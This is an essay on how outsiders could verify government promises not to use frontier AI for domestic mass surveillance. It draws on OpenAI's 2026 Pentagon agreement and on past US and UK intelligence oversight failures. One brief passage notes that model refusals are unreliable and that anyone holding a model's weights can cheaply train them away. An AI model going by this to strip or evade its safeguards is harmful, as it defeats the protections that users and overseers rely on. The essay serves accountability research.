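# Verifying Government Promises Not to Use Frontier AI Against Their Own Populations

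## What governments promise about AI at home, and what verifying it means

Governments are buying frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, for military, intelligence and police work. Some governments and some of their suppliers promise that nobody will use these models for domestic mass surveillance or similar purposes. Verifying such a promise means that someone other than the party that made it gathers evidence on whether the government is keeping it.

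In one prominent case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 27 February 2026 that the company had agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow, the first of which is mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's talks with a rival company, Anthropic, had collapsed shortly before the announcement over limits that looked much the same. On 2 March, after criticism, OpenAI announced a further clause against intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data from commercial brokers.

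Reporters and lawyers asked how outsiders would know whether the Pentagon complied. Neither side released the contract. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), OpenAI's head of national security told one questioner that she had no obligation to share its language. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said in the same article that only releasing it would settle the question. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the parties had not formally signed the new clause, so it may not have been in force.

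Publication would establish what the Pentagon had promised, but not whether its staff kept the promise. OpenAI said it could "independently verify" that nobody crossed the lines, because the models would run only in the cloud, behind filters and monitoring that it controls, with its own security-cleared engineers on hand. This is a claim to verification in the proper sense, since OpenAI is not the Pentagon, but the public would still have to trust what OpenAI says about its own customer.

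### Why AI lowers the cost of surveillance

People used to have much of their privacy because watching them was so much work. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, testimony to a US House subcommittee for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) recalled that tracking one person took a great deal of individual work, and that investigators could not go back and collect a person's past movements. Smartphones and data brokers have made past movements available, and agencies can now buy location histories and similar records, known in the trade as commercially available information, without a warrant. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) cites the US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. He calculates that if only one user in a hundred were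 American, the military would hold sensitive records on nearly a million Americans.

Someone still had to read it all, but a language model can now do that. In Guariglia's example, a model infers that a man belongs to a particular mosque from his visits to its website, his reactions to its social media posts and his phone's location during services. Each record reveals little on its own. Combining them used to take an analyst's time for each person of interest, so agencies had to choose whom to look at. A model can do the same work for a whole population, which lets agencies choose afterwards.

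Much of this may be legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in Nolan's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that US law lets agencies buy such data and does not restrict analysing it with AI, even where the result amounts to mass surveillance. In Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026), the researcher Wolfie Christl warns that errors and bias in opaque systems can magnify the harm these profiles do.

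Automation also removes people who might object. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. It argues that replacing officials and soldiers with AI systems could remove that check. But it adds that auditors could in principle follow AI systems more closely than human bureaucrats, because the systems automatically create records of their work. That advantage depends on who keeps the records and who may read them.

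None of this proves that a US agency is profiling everyone with a frontier model. Part of Guariglia's complaint is that official secrecy keeps plaintiffs and independent auditors from finding out whether one is.

### The surveillance law behind the promises

OpenAI's agreement relies on existing American law, and a few terms from that law come up often. FISA, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, governs surveillance for foreign intelligence. Ordinarily the government must show the FISA court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Chief Justice designates eleven federal district judges to serve on the court. The court usually hears only the government's side, and its orders are classified when issued.

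Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, the court instead approves a whole programme for up to a year, and the agencies then pick the targets without a separate order for each. The targets must be foreigners whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too, and they can later search the stored data for Americans by name. The same report counts 7,413 such searches by the FBI in 2025.

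A "US person" is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, a company incorporated in the United States, or an association with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents. The status has little to do with where somebody lives. A foreign student on a temporary visa may spend years in Ohio without becoming a US person, so a promise that protects only US persons leaves out part of the population.

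### Four kinds of promise

A government can put the same assurance in a statute, an executive policy, a contract or a public statement, but these differ in who can withdraw it and who has standing to complain.

| Kind of promise | Who can withdraw it | Who might rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, by repeal or by letting it expire | Citizens, through the courts; legislators |
| Executive policy | The president or the head of the agency | Officials under orders to follow it; legislators who question them |
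| Contract term | The government and the supplier, by agreement | The supplier |
| Public statement | Whoever made it | Citizens and the supplier's staff, with little legal force behind them |

Statutes are the most durable of these, though Section 702 shows that they can expire. It was repealed on 12 June 2026 under an expiry date that Congress had written into the law (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Court orders already in force let the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). After that, the power ends, along with the limits Congress had attached to it on searching for Americans. Shortly before the lapse, the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order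 authorising surveillance to fill the gap, which would replace the statute with executive policy.

Such policies are easy to undo. Forethought notes that the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons rest on a directive that the department could rescind at any time. Officials can also secretly reinterpret a rule without changing its text. Laperruque recalls that in secret memos in 2001, the Justice Department claimed that the government could lawfully conduct dragnet surveillance of Americans. Government staff treated the memos as law for years before the government withdrew them as unsound.

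A contract can in theory fix the version of a policy that applies to it. OpenAI maintains that its agreement refers to surveillance laws and policies as they exist today, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. Jain told Nolan that he saw nothing in what the company had released to stop the policies from changing. Outsiders cannot resolve that disagreement without the full text, and even if citizens could read it, they would not be parties to the contract.

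The weakest assurance in the OpenAI case concerns the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts communications. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the company's services, and that serving them would require a new agreement. But the two new clauses OpenAI published do not mention those agencies. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the contract contained the exclusion. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) If he is right, the exclusion is a public statement that OpenAI relayed for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon can drop it without breaching anything.

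### Five links in a chain

Checking any of these promises requires five things: a clear rule, a complete list of the government's uses of the AI, an accurate record of what happened in each use, an independent inspector who can read that record, and a consequence if the inspector finds a breach. The inspector cannot say what counts as a breach without a clear rule, and finding one makes little difference if no consequence follows.

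An agency that promises not to profile residents could log every prompt its analysts type and have an outside inspector read every line and find nothing wrong. But another office in the same agency could be using the same model through a contractor's software that nobody listed for inspection. The inspector's report would be accurate about the logs but worse than no report, because it would reassure people who should be worried. Laperruque raises a real version of this problem when he asks whether anything would stop an intelligence agency barred from using OpenAI's models from asking another Pentagon office to run the task.

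Section 702 supplies examples further along the chain. Goitein (2026), in testimony for the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, pointed out that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches, so the actual number may be much higher than the known one. Inspectors cannot review a search that left no record. Independence is also often partial. The FISA court can cut back or end the government's authority to collect, but it depends heavily on the government to report the violations that the government has identified. In 2024, Congress ordered an audit of every FBI search on a US person and gave the work to the Justice Department, which includes the FBI.

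Suppose each of the five links in the chain holds nine times in ten, and the links fail independently. All five then hold in only about 59 per cent of cases (0.9⁵). The figures are invented, and independence is a generous assumption when one government controls several of the links, since an administration with something to hide can narrow the rule, shorten the list and replace the inspector in the same month.

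Breaches sometimes come out anyway. Senator Ron Wyden told The Intercept that whistleblowers had helped him reveal several Pentagon programmes for buying Americans' data. Such leaks bypass the chain, but nobody can arrange them in advance.

### Making a promise believable

Scholars of international relations have long studied a similar problem: how a state can convince others that it will not use a power it holds. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, written at the research institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Patell and Guest (2026) apply that work to AI, asking how the United States might assure rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call a commitment credible when the other side believes the state will uphold it. Assurances that require no sacrifice are "cheap talk" and count for little, because a state with bad intentions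 would give them too.

A costly signal is supposed to be harder to fake, but that depends on when the state bears the cost. Money spent up front is a sunk cost, gone whatever the state does next. Patell and Guest argue that it therefore proves little here, since an aggressive state gains at least as much as a restrained one from looking restrained and will pay the same price to do so. Tying one's hands, which means arranging to suffer later for breaking one's word, works better in principle. A state can do this by promising in public, which puts its reputation at stake. Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure, or making the forbidden act impossible, for example with AI models that refuse to help. But nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply train the refusals away.

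For tied hands to hold, the penalty for a breach must exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain, and it must be larger still if the breach might stay secret. Let G be the gain from a breach, C the penalty, and p the chance that the breach is discovered. A government that simply weighs gain against loss keeps its promise only if p × C is greater than G. The penalty must therefore be more than ten times the gain if the chance of discovery is one in ten, but only a little over twice the gain if the chance is one in two. Verification raises p. It need not make discovery certain, which fits Patell and Guest's view that partial reassurance can be worth having when the other side is merely unsure.

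Intentions also change, which Patell and Guest call "type shift", so a promise from today's officials is poor evidence of what their successors will do. Section 702 is a domestic example. Sledge reports that Democratic support for renewing the law collapsed in the spring of 2026, when President Trump picked a loyalist, Bill Pulte, to lead the intelligence community temporarily. Transparency that outlasts any one set of officials is a partial remedy. Patell and Guest suggest, for instance, that the Pentagon stop using a secrecy status that lets it confine details of its most sensitive programmes to a few senior members and staff of the congressional committees.

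The theory applies imperfectly to promises made at home. The domestic case looks easier in one respect, because voters have an obvious interest in a promise not to spy on them, whereas Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign rival. But voters must first learn of the breach, and a rival state is much better placed to do that. It has its own intelligence service to look for violations and its own army to punish them, while a population has neither. The government that the population wants to check decides what is classified, directs the police, and often appoints the inspector or can dismiss him. It can also use the surveillance on the people who would punish it for breaking the promise. Guariglia cites China, where the authorities use AI on social media posts and camera footage to find dissidents, and Forethought warns that cheap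 data processing could let a government prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale.

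## How past promises about domestic spying were broken under oversight

Intelligence agencies were under limits on domestic spying long before frontier AI existed, and they broke those limits several times. Two courts and a Senate committee have since published unusually detailed accounts of what happened, quoting internal memos and sworn statements. There is still little public information about government use of AI, so these older cases are the best evidence of where oversight tends to fail.

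### Spying with no outside inspector

In 1975 the US Senate appointed a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the country's intelligence agencies. According to the Senate's history, the committee's staff, which peaked at 150, identified programmes the public had never known about, including the NSA operations SHAMROCK and MINARET.

The SHAMROCK programme gave the NSA copies of telegrams. In August 1945 Army officers asked three American telegraph companies for the messages that foreign governments sent over their lines. The companies' lawyers warned that this would be illegal in peacetime. The companies agreed anyway, on condition that the Attorney General personally protect them from lawsuits, as the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* recounts. Officials gave further assurances in 1947 and 1949, and there is no evidence that the companies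 sought any after that. By the programme's later years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month.

The NSA never told the companies that it was analysing Americans' telegrams and passing them to other agencies, and the companies apparently never asked for an assurance that it was not. They kept supplying the telegrams until May 1975 without seeing what the NSA did with them. An AI company that cannot see how its customer uses a model would be in much the same position.

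Under MINARET, the NSA searched intercepted messages for names. From 1967 the FBI, the Secret Service, the military and the CIA gave it lists of Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements, hoping to learn whether foreign governments were behind the movements. About 1,200 American names appeared on these lists over six years, some 950 of them from the FBI. The NSA sent roughly 2,000 reports based on these searches. The committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control.

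An intelligence directive required the NSA to leave out messages between private Americans, yet the agency estimated that a tenth of the programme's reports came from such messages. In July 1969 NSA officials wrote a charter for the programme, and one of its stated aims was to "restrict the knowledge" that the agency was collecting this material. Staff gave the reports no serial numbers, left the NSA's name off them and kept them out of the regular files, where an inspector would have looked.

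The Justice Department learned of the lists almost by accident. In 1973 Henry Petersen, a senior official there, asked agencies whether they had used electronic surveillance in a criminal case, and their replies led him to a programme he had never heard of. He and the Attorney General judged the lists to be of "questionable legality", and the NSA stopped using them that year.

The FBI's counterintelligence programme, COINTELPRO, went beyond surveillance and set out to "disrupt" groups and "neutralize" individuals. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes anonymous letters meant to break up marriages, and one telling a Chicago gang leader that the Black Panthers planned to kill him. Agents also sent Martin Luther King a tape from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless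 he killed himself. The man who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years testified that he had never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a planned action was lawful. COINTELPRO came to light after burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971 and sent copies to newspapers.

All three programmes lacked an outside inspector. The committee found that presidents and attorneys general had virtually given up supervising the agencies, and that Congress rarely asked how the agencies spent their money. Congress responded by setting up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, the FISA court. In the cases that follow, someone outside the agency was responsible for checking what it did.

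### The telephone records

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the government ask the FISA court for records "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court accepted a much wider reading of this than an ordinary reader would have expected, and allowed the NSA to collect telephone companies' call records in bulk every day. The records showed which numbers had called which, but not what anyone said. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of American court cases, the programme had begun on executive authority alone, and the court then renewed its approval about every 90 days.

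The NSA argued that terrorists disguised their communications, so analysts needed a complete archive to trace them. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), Judge Reggie Walton acknowledged how far this stretched the statute. Nearly all the records concerned people who were not under FBI investigation, and he wrote that this alone would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse the request.

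The court had agreed because the government promised strict limits on access. Analysts could search the archive only with a telephone number for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups. Because the word "relevant" no longer limited what the NSA collected, the privacy of everyone else in the archive depended mainly on that access rule.

The NSA broke this promise from the start. The agency kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and a computer compared the list with the incoming call records every day. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935, or about 11 per cent, had met the standard. But in August 2006 the NSA had told the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the standard. It gave the court a similar description in every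 later report up to December 2008.

The agency said some staff thought the rule covered only "archived" data, not records that had just arrived. Walton wrote that this "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive the records, so under that reading it could choose whether to follow the rule.

The false description had begun with a draft by one of the agency's lawyers, who asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true". None of them corrected it. The NSA later told the court that the reviewers had understood the draft's terms differently, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. At a hearing in August 2006, a judge had asked the agency's witness to affirm that the first report was accurate, but this was of little use because the agency itself had misunderstood the facts.

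In another violation, 31 analysts searched the archive over five days in April 2008 using 2,373 numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. They did not realise they were searching the archive. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately, but two analysts later searched with 280 unchecked numbers. In February 2009, an internal review found that a second automated tool had been searching the archive with unapproved numbers since 2006. Walton concluded that the access rules had "never functioned effectively", and that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether it was complying.

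The alert list came to light after Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009, according to a memorandum that the U.S. government (2009) filed with the court. Later that day the lawyers emailed to check that they had understood how the list worked, and six days later the government notified the court. The violation had lasted more than two and a half years, through repeated renewals.

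Walton let the NSA continue collecting the records, but barred it from searching them without the court's permission in each case, except to avert an imminent threat to life. He also asked for evidence that the programme was worth keeping. In nearly three years it had produced 275 reports to the FBI, and the government could point to three preliminary investigations that the FBI had opened because of it.

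Oversight failed here in two ways. The court accepted a reading of "relevant" that removed most of the word's ordinary meaning, and it then relied on the agency it was supervising to explain how the system worked.

### A false answer in public

The government still had not acknowledged the programme when James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, testified at an open Senate hearing on 12 March 2013. Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," then added "not wittingly."

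Wyden knew from his seat on the intelligence committee that this was wrong, but he could not say so in public because the programme was classified. The public found out through a leak. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The first they published was a FISA court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Clapper then apologised to the committee's chair, calling his answer "clearly erroneous" and saying he had not been thinking of the telephone records. Wyden said his office had sent Clapper the question a day in advance.

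This case differs from the alert list because an overseer already had the facts. He had no lawful way to use them in public, so the false answer stood for almost three months and might have stood for years.

### Messages the court did not know about

After the Snowden disclosures, the government declassified several Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rulings, including an October 2011 *Memorandum Opinion* on collection under Section 702. The NSA obtained about 91 per cent of the internet messages it collected under that law directly from internet companies. The rest came from "upstream" collection, which intercepts traffic as it passes through the internet's main cables.

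Section 702 required procedures to prevent the NSA from intentionally acquiring a message when it knew the sender and all the recipients were in the United States. The government had told the court that upstream collection picked up individual messages to or from a target, and some that mentioned a target. It had also said technical measures would keep out purely domestic messages, except in cases that were only "theoretically possible".

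On 2 May 2011, while seeking a renewal, the government told the court in a letter of "clarification" that the NSA was in fact collecting whole internet "transactions". A transaction can contain many separate messages, such as the list that loads when somebody opens a webmail inbox. If any of them referred to a target, the NSA received them all. It had been doing this since before the court first approved the Section 702 programme in 2008.

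The court wanted to know how many purely domestic messages this brought in. The NSA randomly sampled 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions it had collected upstream in the first half of 2011, and its staff reviewed them by hand. The sample contained 5,081 bundles, ten of which held at least one purely domestic message. The NSA estimated from this that it had acquired between 996 and 4,965 bundles containing purely domestic messages in those six months, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

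But nine-tenths of the transactions contained only a single message, and the NSA had not checked those for domestic ones. When the court raised this, the agency gave no estimate and said only that domestic messages should be no more common among the single messages than among the bundles. The judge, John Bates, made his own estimate using the rate among the bundles, which was 10 out of 5,081, or 0.197 per cent. Applied to 11,925,000 single messages, that rate gives about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year. Adding the 10,000 bundles gives 56,000, the annual figure that The Japan Times (2013) and others reported when the opinion became public.

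That total is an upper estimate. It rests on ten cases, and the NSA could not tell whether another 224 bundles in the sample contained domestic messages. It is also only about 0.2 per cent of the 26.5 million transactions the NSA collected upstream each year. The government similarly argued that constitutionally protected messages were a small share of what the bundles contained. Bates replied that tens of thousands a year was still a very large number. He also noted that nobody could establish the exact figure, because there were too many transactions to review.

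He was openly annoyed at having been misinformed. In a footnote he wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The first concerned the alert list, and the second concerned the bulk collection of data about internet messages, which the court had authorised in 2004. The government had repeatedly assured the court that it was collecting only what the orders allowed, then admitted that virtually every record included some unauthorised data. The NSA did not detect this until a review it finished in August 2009.

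Bates ruled that the NSA's handling of many of the bundles violated both the statute and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. He gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop collecting the bundles. The government kept collecting them and, according to a later opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, adopted new rules on 31 October 2011 that restricted access to the bundles most likely to contain domestic messages.

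This time the failure was in the list of uses. For three years, the court had been reviewing rules for a different kind of collection from the one the NSA was carrying out.

### The inspector MI5 did not tell

Britain's domestic security service, MI5, had a well-equipped inspector. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created an Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The Commissioner's office inspects the intelligence agencies, and its judges must approve warrants signed by the Home Secretary. MI5 had to destroy intercepted material once it no longer had grounds to keep it, and to report serious breaches of the safeguards within ten working days of establishing that they had occurred.

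*Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023) is a ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, in a case that two campaign groups brought against MI5. It concerns an MI5 computer system that the judgment calls only the "technology environment". The tribunal found that from late 2014 there were serious failings in how MI5 reviewed and deleted the data it held. An internal paper likened much of the system to the "wild west". Another, from March 2017, said that MI5 could not assure outsiders that it was handling information lawfully. MI5 did not alert its inspector until February 2019, and has since accepted that it should have done so in 2016.

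Earlier inspectors had come close to uncovering MI5's failings. After the Snowden disclosures, the commissioner then responsible for interception asked the agencies for a full account of every database that held intercepted material. His office inspected MI5 in November 2013 and found that it was keeping some material too long. A commissioner returned on 26 November 2014 and concluded that the level of compliance was good. Eight days earlier, MI5 had noted in an internal minute that it was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need. The tribunal did not accept that MI5 had answered the inspectors improperly at that stage, because MI5 was not yet aware of the wider failings.

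MI5 later knew about the problem, and its choice of words helped to hide it. It recorded its failure to follow the law in a register of "risks", which it shared with the Home Office from 2016. Home Office officials understood a risk as something that might go wrong in future, so they never established whether MI5 was already breaking the law. In October 2018 MI5 told them that it no longer needed to brief the commissioner, because the risk rating had improved from red to amber. That same month, MI5's board heard that its systems were not handling data as the law required. The tribunal quoted a Canadian judge who had criticised similar language in his country's intelligence service. He wrote that an agency may weigh a risk against the benefits of an operation, but may not do the same with an illegal act.

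In December 2018 an internal paper warned MI5's board that the commissioner would see a failure to report as a significant breach of trust. A committee of the board decided on 24 January 2019 to tell him. A week later MI5's deputy head wrote to the commissioner that work to implement the new Act had "gone well so far". MI5 did not brief him until 27 February. Inspectors arrived on 18 March. On 5 April, less than six weeks after the briefing, the commissioner ruled that MI5 had been holding data unlawfully, a breach that had lasted more than four years.

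The tribunal held that the Home Secretary had acted unlawfully in issuing warrants without asking about the failings. But it refused to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data, saying that this would badly damage national security and that MI5 had kept only a small proportion of the material too long. It also said there was no evidence that anyone had been harmed. That is weak reassurance, since people whose data MI5 kept had no way of knowing.

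The Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, called the failings "historic" (Euronews, 2023). But in *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5*, Privacy International (2023), one of the groups that brought the case, said that MI5 had disregarded the law "at its highest levels". The tribunal called the delay a "serious misjudgement" but had no evidence that any officer had tried to hide information.

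### Honest mistakes and self-reporting

Defenders of the agencies reply that many of these violations were unintentional and that the agencies reported them. The record largely supports this for the cases since 1978. The government itself told the FISA court about the alert list and the bundled messages. Bates accepted that the NSA collected whole bundles because it could not technically separate the messages inside them, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted that the collection did not target Americans. MINARET's managers, by contrast, set out to conceal the program.

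Having somebody to report to also seems to have helped bring violations to light sooner. SHAMROCK lasted almost 30 years, while the later violations went on for roughly three to five years before the responsible court or inspector learned of them. This comparison covers only violations that eventually surfaced.

Self-reporting is much weaker evidence that an agency is keeping its promises overall. An agency can report only what it has noticed, and the NSA told the court about the alert list only after lawyers from another department had asked how it worked. An agency can also choose when to disclose a problem it knows about, as MI5's managers did with a serious one.

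An innocent explanation for a broken promise does not make the promise more reliable. Intent matters in deciding whether to punish somebody, but the FISA court approved the telephone programme based on a false description, and would have done so whether that description was a lie or a mistake. These mistakes also gave the agencies more data or easier access to it. Analysts would presumably have complained within hours if an error had locked them out of a database, but nobody inside had the same reason to notice an error that let them see too much. Such mistakes can therefore last a long time even in an agency full of honest people.

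The failures in these cases fall into five types, each of which suggests a test for any scheme to verify how a government uses AI.

| Type of failure | Examples | Test for an AI promise |
|---|---|---|
| Redefined words | "Relevant" took in the call records of people under no investigation; MI5 listed breaches of the law as "risks" | Can officials change what the rule means without outsiders finding out? |
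| Self-reporting | The FISA court relied on the NSA's description of the alert list; MI5 decided when to brief its inspector | Can the inspector obtain evidence that the agency did not select? |
| Systems nobody understood | No one at the NSA understood the whole telephone-records system; MI5 did not know what data its system held | Can someone name every system that uses the model and explain what each one does with the data? |
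| False testimony | Clapper denied that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans | Can an overseer who knows that a public statement is false correct it? |
| Late discovery | SHAMROCK lasted almost 30 years, and MI5's failings more than four | How long could a breach continue before anyone outside the agency learned of it? |

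## Wording a promise so that a breach can be recognised

NSA staff exempted an entire system from a court's access rule by deciding that the rule covered only "archived" records. A promise about AI needs wording that leaves less room for such reinterpretation. One practical standard is that two inspectors, working separately from the same clause and case file, should reach the same verdict. If they can reasonably differ, the agency can choose whichever reading suits it, and better records of what it did will not settle whether it broke the promise. Drafters can test the wording before anyone signs by having lawyers for each side judge the same invented cases separately and then comparing their answers.

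### OpenAI's clauses, phrase by phrase

The February agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It required intelligence work to comply with a list of laws when handling private information, and it barred the models' use for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". In March OpenAI announced two more sentences. The first opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including by buying or using commercial data about them.

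The weakest word in the February text is "unconstrained", because almost every monitoring programme has some constraint. An inspector could have called the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records constrained because it had court-ordered access rules, even though those rules failed from the first day. The closing words, "as consistent with these authorities", weaken the text further, because a lawyer could read them as allowing any monitoring that the listed laws allow.

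"Consistent with applicable laws" raises a similar problem. OpenAI says that the Pentagon already considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. On that reading, the phrase only explains the ban. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that it could instead be a condition on the ban. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the wording leaves interpretation to the Pentagon and therefore adds no independent prohibition. If she is right, the sentence forbids only what was already illegal, and even illegality would be hard to establish. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, on the blog inrearkansas, argues that there is so little case law on national security that few practices are definitely illegal, and that a use that is only arguably illegal does not breach a promise to stay within the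 law.

The word "intentionally" has a reasonable purpose, because without it an analyst might breach the contract by asking for a summary of a foreign document that happened to name an American. But it also excuses far more. Laperruque notes that when agencies collect Americans' data under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much intelligence work outside FISA, they generally treat the collection as incidental, even when they expect it. The U.S. Space Force (2026), for example, tells its units that sensitive purchased datasets are likely to contain information about US persons. A unit that buys such a dataset knowing this can still say that it wanted information about other people.

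Intent is also difficult to inspect, because a log can record what an analyst asked a model but seldom records why. The government described most of the violations that the FISA court dealt with between 2009 and 2011 as mistakes, so a ban on intentional surveillance might not have covered them. Tillipman proposes defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or requiring set procedures whenever such results appear.

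OpenAI has not published a definition of "domestic surveillance". Ordinary readers would probably include searching a database for a neighbour's name, but Laperruque explains that the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, told The Intercept he doubted that the Pentagon would count using a model to build dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases as surveillance. The March addition helps by mentioning the "use" of commercial data, but only where the use amounts to tracking, surveillance or monitoring, terms that also have no published definition.

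Even if the contract does exclude the NSA, the exclusion has gaps. OpenAI described the excluded bodies as Pentagon "intelligence agencies like the NSA", which leaves unclear whether it also covers intelligence staff in an ordinary military command. Laperruque asks about joint task forces that include people from the excluded agencies. OpenAI's web page also says that serving those agencies would take "a new agreement", but Axios reported that Altman wrote of "a follow-on modification" to the existing one. A modification could be much easier to arrange and to overlook than a new agreement.

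The published wording gives little support to OpenAI's claim that the contract freezes today's law. Of the authorities it names, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons carries the date of a particular version, 25 January 2023. The surveillance statutes carry the years in which Congress first passed them, and Executive Order 12333 has no date. "Applicable" laws would ordinarily mean the laws in force when somebody uses the model. Because Section 702 has lapsed since March, a freeze might also require an inspector in 2028 to apply limits that no longer exist in law, and the Pentagon could argue that any protection the courts have added since March does not count.

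### Personal data that agencies can buy

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this reasoning to shorter periods. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how agencies avoid the requirement by buying similar records from data brokers, maintaining that they need a warrant only when they compel a company to produce records. The Defense Intelligence Agency has received location data from smartphones in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing histories.

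OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept called this false, citing a report that outside advisers wrote for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). According to ODNI (2022), the intelligence agencies were already acquiring a significant amount of such data. The advisers wrote that the data covered nearly everyone, and that agencies could once have obtained information this sensitive only by targeting a particular person, if at all. Buyers can often identify people in supposedly anonymous datasets by combining those datasets with others.

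The panel also found that the agencies did not know what data they had. Earlier attempts to compile a list from purchasing records had failed. The panel's first recommendation was that the 18 intelligence agencies catalogue what they buy and how they use it. When ODNI released the declassified text, CBS News (2023) reported that the panel thought purchased data could give the government more power to look into private lives than constitutional tradition allows, even with proper controls. The panel did not say whether it thought the purchases were legal, and Laperruque says no independent court has ruled on that.

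A promise to obey the law can permit AI analysis of a whole population's movements. The government's view is that buying the data requires no warrant because nobody was compelled to hand it over, and that searching it later is not surveillance because the agency already holds it. As Samir Jain pointed out, the law does not restrict using AI for the search. Each step may be lawful, but together they produce what most people would call mass surveillance. The agencies' 2024 rules ask for extra safeguards when a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifiable information, but according to Just Security, each agency decides what is substantial.

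The February clause was especially weak here because it protected only "private information". The agencies' rules, as ODNI's panel quotes them, count anything the public can buy as "publicly available". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a phone's location history stopped being private when a broker put it on sale. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reports that Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location, browsing and financial data from brokers, and that the Pentagon refused. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the military may use public information only for authorised national-security missions, under strict oversight. That limits why an agency may use the information but not how many people it may look at.

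The March addition on commercial data is the best part of the published language. On a plain reading, it forbids some things the law allows. But "commercially acquired" may not cover data a company gives the government for free, or records one agency gets from another.

### A ban that one official can lift

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has its own written ban in Directive 139-08, which governs how the department uses AI. A revised version took effect in September 2026. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), it forbids improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals" and improper predictions of people's future behaviour.

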